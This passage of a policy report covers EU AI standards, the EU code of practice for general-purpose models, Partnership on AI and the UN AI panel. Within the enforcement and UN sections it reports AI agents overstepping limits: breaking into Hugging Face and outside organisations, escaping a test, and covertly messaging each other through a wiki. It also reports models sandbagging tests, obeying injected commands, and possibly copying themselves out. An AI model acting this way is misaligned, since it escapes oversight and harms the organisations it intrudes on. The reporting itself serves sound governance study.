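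CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. National bodies can still vote against a draft at the enquiry. If five people already wrote most of a standard, using a small drafting group may have changed less in practice than the formal rules suggest. But the decision still gave up some of the committee's openness for speed, on the drafts where agreement had been hardest to reach.

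### The position in late 2026

By 21 October 2026 the Commission had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. The other standards were still in development.

Sources give different dates for EN 18286 because they refer to different steps. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. The European Parliament gives October as the month of publication, which matches the decision in the Official Journal.

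ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the standard covers only part of what a company has to prove. A maker of hiring software can now get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, though it still has no cited standard for testing the software's accuracy or robustness.

Lawmakers meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital rules on 19 November 2025, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported, about a month after CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures. The part on AI became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but the regulation itself is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine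 days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

JTC 21's unfinished standards were only one reason for the postponement. The regulation's preamble also cites delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for assessing whether systems comply. These delays might have led lawmakers to postpone the rules even if every standard had been ready.

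In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting that would cut the average time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286, JTC 21's first result, took 41 months from the first request to its citation, which would meet that target if counting from the request. That is quick for a European standard, but the original AI Act timetable left much less time than these standards usually need.

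### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

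The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the second judgment doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The complainant had suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban those companies, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which experts work for them.

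The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't fully satisfied either. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had the legal power to require more openness.

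Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, but she did not order the publication of the minutes or the experts' affiliations.

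### Effects on the law and on developers

So far, JTC 21 has had more effect on the law's timetable than on any company's models. Its delays contributed to a 16-month postponement of the first high-risk rules. No frontier developer has publicly attributed a change in a model to the committee's drafts. Developers had little reason to change their models, since the Commission cited no standard until October 2026 and the obligations it covers don't start until December 2027.

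The finished standards could still affect model developers through their customers. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to explain how accurate and robust the tool is, and may need information from the model's developer to do so. One small software company has little power over Google or OpenAI, but if thousands of companies follow the same standard, they will ask for much the same information, and a developer that supplies it will have an advantage in selling to them.

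A developer could meet most of this demand without changing the model. It could publish more test results, add a logging feature, offer a special contract for high-risk uses, or forbid those uses if they earn too little to justify the trouble. Changes to documents and product features therefore seem much more likely than a delayed release.

The effect on models will depend mostly on the unfinished standards for accuracy and robustness. If these only require a company to choose a test and record the result, developers can change little. Requiring a specific test would put more pressure on developers, because customers could compare models on it and switch to one that did better. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

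## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, until harmonised standards exist. Around a thousand participants commented on drafts. The code is backed by law, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. If a broad consultation can change what frontier developers do, the code is one of the most likely places to find evidence of it.

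### What the AI Act requires anyway

Article 53 of the AI Act requires these developers to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* summarises.

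Both sets of duties began on 2 August 2025, whether or not a company signed the code. Enforcement started in August 2026 for new models and starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to the Commission's timetable as reproduced by Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency.

The code explains in more detail how to meet these duties, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. But Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signing brings no presumption of conformity, so the regulator can still find that a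 signatory broke the law.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, starting in September 2024. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, co-author of the interview study on AI standards. Estimates of the number of participants range from "nearly 1,000" to the Commission's "over 1,000". The Commission lists model developers, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups, but doesn't say how many came from each.

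The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. Participants could answer surveys and attend working groups, and model developers also had their own workshops, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Comments on the December draft were due on 15 January, which left little time for a charity with one policy officer to respond over Christmas.

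National bodies can block a text at ISO if enough of them oppose it. Participants in the EU code of practice had no such power and had to persuade its 13 authors, so access to those authors was especially valuable.

### What changed between drafts

Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Euronews, 2025). Civil society groups, by contrast, thought the third draft had given up too much.

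In April 2025 a group of organisations protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, about the third draft of the code (5Rights Foundation, *Civil society’s urgent warning*, 2025). Their main complaint was about its list of risks, which made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights, including those from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

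The final text moved part of the way back towards civil society's position. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the text gives both kinds of abusive image as examples. But they only have to analyse the listed risks that they judge to be systemic. A company could argue that abusive images don't qualify because older models can already produce them, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. Civil society therefore secured a requirement for companies to consider these risks, which is weaker than a requirement to test for them.

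One change to the copyright chapter benefited developers and another benefited copyright holders, though it is less clear who asked for them. An earlier draft would have made signatories obtain adequate information about training material that they hadn't collected with their own web crawlers. A developer that bought a collection of books from a broker, for example, would have had to ask about its origins. LexBlog notes that the final code drops this commitment. The law firm Freshfields found that unqualified commitments had replaced promises to make "best efforts", which favors copyright holders. The chapter also commits signatories to respect robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect.

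### What a signatory must do before release

The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, goes well beyond a request for good management. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer must:

1. Write a safety framework. It defines measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards for each level. It also estimates when the developer will reach the next level. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy.
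2. Run quick tests at chosen points during development, followed by a full assessment before release. The full assessment includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and an estimate of how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. Protect the model from theft. The security measures must at least withstand a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also cover threats from insiders, which can include an AI model trying to copy itself out.
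4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model.
5. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report includes test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any reports by outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluator must show that an exception applies.

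The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, its framework might require certain safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. If a new model comes close to that threshold, the margin for error may require those safeguards even though the model failed the test. Another developer could set a higher threshold and release a similar model without them. The AI Office can question that choice, but the chapter sets no common threshold to judge it against.

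Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks, to justify each release to a regulator, and not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. On paper, these requirements apply to the decision to release a model.

Signatories must also make particular people responsible for risk. One way to meet this requirement is to have an executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or product development. The code's wording on this was unclear enough that the European Commission published a legal study with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), 15 months after the code came out.

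### What it must do after release

After release, a signatory must monitor how its model behaves and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. It doesn't have to give this access if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that the code treats as safe, but it must still monitor the model.

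A developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. It must review its safety framework at least once a year.

If a model contributes to a serious incident, its developer has to report the incident to the AI Office. The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

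| Type of incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

### Who signed

The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026.

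| Position | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, so the list has shrunk. Which companies signed matters more than how many, since only a few of them build models with systemic risk.

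Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules overreach, and it must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, haven't signed the code either.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

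The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release, all of which the safety chapter covers in detail. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then face a fine.

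The August requests came weeks after a series of accidents at leading developers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. All three developers had signed the code, but their commitments hadn't prevented the accidents.

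Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing, because the Act exempts research and mostly regulates products on the market. The Commission says the Act's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The code may be most useful here, because its signatories have agreed in writing to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A voluntary code can't extend the law, but OpenAI or Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that nobody expected safeguards during testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether companies are keeping these commitments.

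Incident reporting has been uneven. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

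The code's deadlines don't clearly apply to the wiki episode, which wasn't obviously a security breach or a case of serious harm. The Next Web wrote in an earlier article that it "fits neither category cleanly". But no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Fortune (2026), so European rules plausibly led to the report to the AI Office. The duty to report comes from the Act, though, and would exist without the code.

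No fine or forced withdrawal under the new powers had become public by early December 2026.

### What the code added

Much of the safety chapter resembles what frontier developers were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks that defined levels of dangerous capability before the experts began writing, and developers already published test results and invited some outsiders to test their models. The table separates these practices from the Act's requirements and the code's additions.

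| Subject | Earlier practice at some developers | Required by the Act | Added by the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Voluntary safety frameworks | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Four compulsory risks, measurable levels and a yearly review |
| Evidence for a release | Published summaries of test results | Document and evaluate the model | An unredacted report with random samples of test results |
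| Outside testing | Testers whom the developer chose | No detailed rules on access | Free access after release and protection from retaliation |
| Incidents | Voluntary disclosure | Report without undue delay | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

The additions mostly give outsiders more information and make existing practices harder to drop. This can matter a good deal because a company can quietly weaken a voluntary framework, while a signatory must record each change, explain it and send the new version to a regulator.

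The code's clearest public effects are on documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI also explained how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that both the code's text and the start of enforcement mattered.

The code's effects on the models themselves are harder to find. Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence, and the summaries they publish can leave out sensitive details, so outsiders can't easily see whether writing a report led a developer to run another test or add a safeguard. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it did what the code prescribes for a company that finds a risk unacceptable, but news reports attributed the decision to the concerns of OpenAI's own researchers. No frontier developer has publicly said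 that it delayed a model because of the code.

Meta is a possible comparison because it has the same legal duties as the signatories but hasn't signed the code. If Google and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much better access than Meta did, the code would be a likely explanation, though the difference might instead reflect attitudes the companies held before any of them had to decide whether to sign.

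### Whether developers had too much access

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving technology companies "structural advantages" in the drafting. Citing interviews and lobby papers, they argued that the companies had used their better access to weaken the rules. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

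The criticism grew sharper near the end of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that a few leading American companies had privileged access to the Commission while the drafters were finishing the text. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that most model developers had reportedly seen the full final draft when Parliament hadn't.

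*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that Virkkunen presented the involvement of AI companies as a strength. There is a practical case for involving them, because signing is voluntary. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all refused to sign, as Meta did, the AI Office would have had to work out with each of them what a few general sentences of law required. Developers also know things the drafters needed to know, such as how long a test takes and which information would help a thief. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, and CCIA, a technology industry group, still considered the final code too prescriptive.

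But the Commission had more bargaining power than this argument implies. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and persuade the regulator that its own approach is good enough, so it has a reason to accept some rules it dislikes. The Commission also could have won the companies' support without showing them a draft before everyone else. It could have held the same technical workshops, published a record of what developers asked for, and given the final draft to companies, civil society and Parliament on the same day.

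## Partnership on AI: a voluntary forum of firms and civil society

Partnership on AI is a non-profit in which technology companies work with universities and campaign groups on the social effects of AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, according to its own timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*. It relies on its members' willingness to take part, whereas the EU's code is backed by a regulator. It publishes research and guidance, and has a liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committee.

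### Partners, board and money

In its *2023 Annual Report*, the Partnership counted 119 partners in 17 countries: 74 civil society groups, 26 academic institutions and 19 companies. Its report for 2025 names about 140 (Partnership on AI, 2026), including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Anthropic's absence is a little odd, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat on the Partnership's board in 2017, before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic staff have helped write the Partnership's guidance.

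The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. Directors approve new partners and the overall strategy, while staff and working groups decide what each project concludes. Of the 14 directors in the 2023 report, seven were from large technology companies, six were from foundations, universities, research institutes and the BBC, and one was from OpenAI. The board was therefore evenly split only if OpenAI counted as a non-profit. The Partnership did list OpenAI under civil society, along with UNICEF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). OpenAI had a non-profit parent, but by then it was selling one of the world's best-known AI products.

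Every member company makes an annual donation, which it can't earmark for a particular project. The Partnership took in $9.0 million in 2024, after five years of spending more than it earned, according to tax records in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. The Partnership's *2024 Annual Report* says companies supplied 80% of that year's revenue, which would be about $7.2 million. Their share fell to 53% in 2025, while philanthropic funders' share rose from 14% to 47%. In May 2026 the Partnership received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders.

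This shift should make it easier for the Partnership to publish findings that companies dislike, but the companies still have power over it because it needs their cooperation to find out what they do.

### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights group Access Now left in October 2020, after about a year as a partner. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had joined to affect how companies behave, but did not find that the Partnership had changed their attitude or got them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but partners' views differed too widely for the Partnership to support one.

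Terah Lyons, then the executive director, told VentureBeat (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that a multi-stakeholder process can't be rushed. The Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, though joining a contest is a weak example of the change Access Now was asking for. She also said the Partnership's work had influenced how companies handled fairness internally, but declined to name the participants.

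Facial recognition was a difficult test for the Partnership because Amazon and Microsoft both sold it. Both paused sales to American police in June 2020, during mass protests. The Partnership had published educational material on the technology without taking a position on its use. Lyons said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most impact. It had, however, opposed an algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons used to decide which prisoners to release early.

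More than half of the partners were non-profits at the time, but Access Now's experience suggests that a majority of the members has little power when companies don't have to act on what the members say. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which VentureBeat also named as members in 2020, were missing from the partner list by 2023, though perhaps for reasons other than Access Now's. The ACLU also campaigned against facial recognition, but it stayed, and one of its staff joined the board in 2024.

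### Disclosing AI-generated media

In February 2023 the Partnership launched a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI. Ten organisations supported it at first, and 18 had signed up by the end of the year. Supporters agreed to follow its practices on consent, disclosure and transparency, which apply to companies that build the tools, people who create the media, and platforms or publishers that distribute it.

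Disclosure can be direct, such as a label that viewers see, or indirect, such as information embedded in a file. For example, an image generator might record in each file that AI made the picture, and a social network could read that record and show a label. The two companies need compatible formats to do this, which may explain why companies found it easier to cooperate on disclosure than on facial recognition.

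Supporters also had to write a case study. The Partnership published 16 in 2024, including one of its own and others from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Adobe and TikTok. The first set covered transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses, and the second covered direct disclosure. Google's came in a final round in 2025, along with those of two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa. By then 18 supporters had submitted case studies, as many as had signed up by the end of 2023. That is a good result for a body that can't punish anyone, and it meant that competing companies had described in public how they handled the same problem.

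It is less clear what the companies did differently. The Partnership wrote in its 2024 report that supporters had explored how its practices "could be applied to real-world use cases", but in a later timeline it described the same 16 studies as reports on "adoption". Because each organisation wrote about its own work, a case study can show that OpenAI or Meta had a way of disclosing AI-generated images, but not that the company would have lacked one without the framework.

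OpenAI's endorsements are also inconclusive. In the 2023 report, Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, praised the framework as a step towards "collectively working out ways to address the global challenges presented by AI progress". A different OpenAI employee used the same phrase in the 2024 report. Neither named a product or policy that OpenAI had changed.

The Partnership also says that conversations among its members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a technical standard for recording where a media file came from. This could be the Partnership's largest effect on products, though informal conversations leave little evidence for others to check.

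### What the 2023 guidance asked of frontier developers

On 24 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Partnership on AI (2023) released draft guidance on deploying foundation models, which are roughly the same systems as "general-purpose models". More than 40 institutions helped write it. The working group included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but the text doesn't represent those companies' views.

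On the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, developers select their type of model and how they plan to release it, and get a list of suitable practices. The longest list, with all 22 guidelines, is for frontier models that customers can use but not download. The Partnership advised developers to restrict access to frontier models until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate, rather than start with an open release.

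For a frontier model with restricted access, the minimum practices include:

- Before development, forecast what the model will be able to do, start with a smaller version, and write a "pre-systems card" that discloses the planned data, tests and safeguards.
- Before release, give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to do their work. Publish the test methods and results, except where the details could cause harm.
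- After release, monitor the model, notify regulators and partners of critical incidents, and have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring it.

A "safety case", a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop, is only an optional extra.

The pre-systems card was probably the most demanding idea, because a company would have to disclose its plans before the research began. Other parts of the guidance leave the hardest decisions to developers. The guidance recommends that each company define for itself when it should not release a model, and sets no common threshold. It refers developers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for help with evaluation methods. Civil society therefore influenced which subjects a developer should cover, but had much less influence over what would count as a dangerous result.

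### Whether any developer followed it

Any frontier developer's later safety policy is hard to trace to this guidance. Several companies published safety policies in the same week, but they did so because the UK government (2023) had asked them to before its summit. Google DeepMind dates the request to September in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, a month before the Partnership released its draft, and Meta also describes its document as a response to the request. Companies had also made voluntary commitments to the White House that year. Because company employees helped write the guidance, any resemblance might mean that the Partnership had written down what the companies were already doing.

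The Partnership's own claims of influence on frontier developers are mostly about narrower documents.

| Year | The Partnership's claim | What it could have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data work | Pay and conditions for people who label training data |
| 2022 | Meta cited its advice on publishing AI research when it released the language model OPT-175B | How Meta released the model or explained the release |
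| 2023 | OpenAI committed to its guidelines on data work for GPT-4 | Pay and conditions for people who label training data |
| 2023 | Three partners cited the foundation model guidance | Unclear, as the 2023 report doesn't name them |

The claims about data work are the most promising. The foundation model guidance includes similar practices: pay above the local living wage, clear instructions, the right to refuse a task, and a simple way to report problems. These cost money and mainly benefit people outside the company, so a developer has little commercial reason to adopt them unprompted. If the Partnership led OpenAI or Google DeepMind to get a contractor to raise wages, it would have changed how a company builds its models, but outsiders can't easily check whether this happened. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the Partnership found that developers had published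 no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

None of these claims involves a delayed release or a pre-systems card.

### Text for governments to reuse

The Partnership has better evidence that governments read its work. Its 2024 report links to documents that cite the Partnership, three from NIST and others from the US Departments of Labor and State. The OECD lists the Partnership's foundation model guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. A citation doesn't show that the Partnership changed what an agency wrote, but a text that companies and campaigners have already discussed gives agencies a convenient starting point.

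The EU code of practice was the best opportunity to give this kind of text legal backing. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), the Partnership offered its guidance as a model for the drafters, and it later listed its contribution to the code among its achievements. The guidance and the code both call for outside evaluation, monitoring after release and incident reporting. However, the first draft of the code had already appeared when the Partnership published its advice, and around a thousand other participants were commenting on the code. Many of them would have known the same ideas from elsewhere, so the resemblance is weak evidence that any clause came from the Partnership.

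### Checking on developers

When the Partnership released its 2023 guidance, it promised yearly case examples or analysis of how developers applied it. It now publishes a yearly progress report, but the report covers only four practices that apply after a model's release: sharing information on how people use the model, supporting research on its social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The reports don't show whether developers follow the guidance on training or testing.

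*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Tanjaya and Pratt, came out in 2025 and gave more than 70 examples of what organisations were doing. It named misaligned incentives as one of the main obstacles and recommended that policymakers consider where rules were needed, which suggests that the Partnership itself doubted voluntary guidance would be enough.

The 2026 edition reviewed 13 developers, which Smith (2026) names in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. Six of them, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the Partnership's 2025 partner list, so companies that don't join can still be compared. The leading developers had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models. Most of the others had made only limited progress on reporting incidents, and the public still didn't know how common serious incidents were. Several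 of the 13 help fund the Partnership, so its decision to publish these results is some evidence of its independence.

Outside evidence is less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers' transparency about foundation models fell in 2025 after improving the year before. That doesn't directly contradict the Partnership, which looked only at practices after release. Comparisons between years are also imperfect, partly because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added new indicators to its yearly measure.

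*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) suggests why progress is slow. Its interviews indicate that developers often give low priority to disclosing things like data sources and content moderation labour, unless disclosure helps them sell a product or comply with a regulation. Peer pressure from a forum seems to be a weaker incentive than sales or regulation.

The Partnership is planning a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their actions and results. It will open to the public in spring 2027, according to a Partnership press release. A separate annual report will assess whether these actions work, with advice from people outside the partner network. This could correct the main weakness of the synthetic media case studies, in which supporters described their own work. But the Hub only invites organisations to contribute, so a developer that drops a safety practice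 won't have to report it.

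## The United Nations: the scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the ITU

The United Nations, which has 193 member states, has recently created a scientific panel on AI that reports every year and a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its digital agency, the ITU, has also begun work on AI agents. None of the three can give orders to companies, so they affect frontier developers only if governments or the developers themselves act on their work.

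### How the panel got its members

UN members agreed to create the panel in September 2024, as part of a wider agreement on technology called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's rules without a vote in August 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write one report a year, plus shorter briefs if they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may tell governments that safety tests are unreliable, for instance, but not which law to pass. It can't cover military AI, and the resolution gives it no right to inspect a model or demand documents from a company.

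Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that negotiators argued most about the panel's independence from governments. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to limit large technology companies' influence on the panel.

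The Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call and proposed a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. Three UN bodies, including the ITU, reviewed 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press report *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The 40 selected come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the EU code of practice, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

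By the time the list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States had turned against the panel and asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the panel went ahead.

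### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Much of the report covers jobs, education, health and human rights. Its findings on frontier AI begin with the small number of organisations that build it. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies built 91% of these models. The panel concluded that many decisions about safeguards, access and release therefore "sit inside private firms".

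Those firms also produce most of the evidence about whether their models are safe. They design most of the tests and set the thresholds at which they restrict a model, and no outside body routinely verifies either. Although some disclosures are compulsory, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel wrote that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas independent bodies assess medicines and aircraft to a common standard.

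Even developers acting in good faith may give regulators misleading results, because tests are becoming less reliable. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and they may be able to perform worse on purpose. For example, a model that can break into a company's network might deliberately fail a test of that ability, giving its developer a falsely reassuring score.

The panel was most worried about agents, which can use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. They are also easy to hijack. In one set of tests, attackers hid commands in documents and code read by widely used coding agents, which ran the commands in up to 84% of attempts. Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, giving governments a much more vivid example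 than any in the report.

The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their effects are rarely measured. It listed ISO and IEC's AI committee, the IEEE and the Frontier Model Forum among the places where developers, governments and scientists already talk, but described each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggested a permanent UN platform as one promising option. That conclusion suits a UN body and comes close to the policy advice the panel is supposed to avoid.

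### Where the evidence came from

The panel can only review existing research, so it learned about frontier models much as any other careful reader would. Its warning about developers' goodwill cites the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author is also Bengio. Its account of how well Anthropic's Mythos model can hack cites Anthropic's announcement and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

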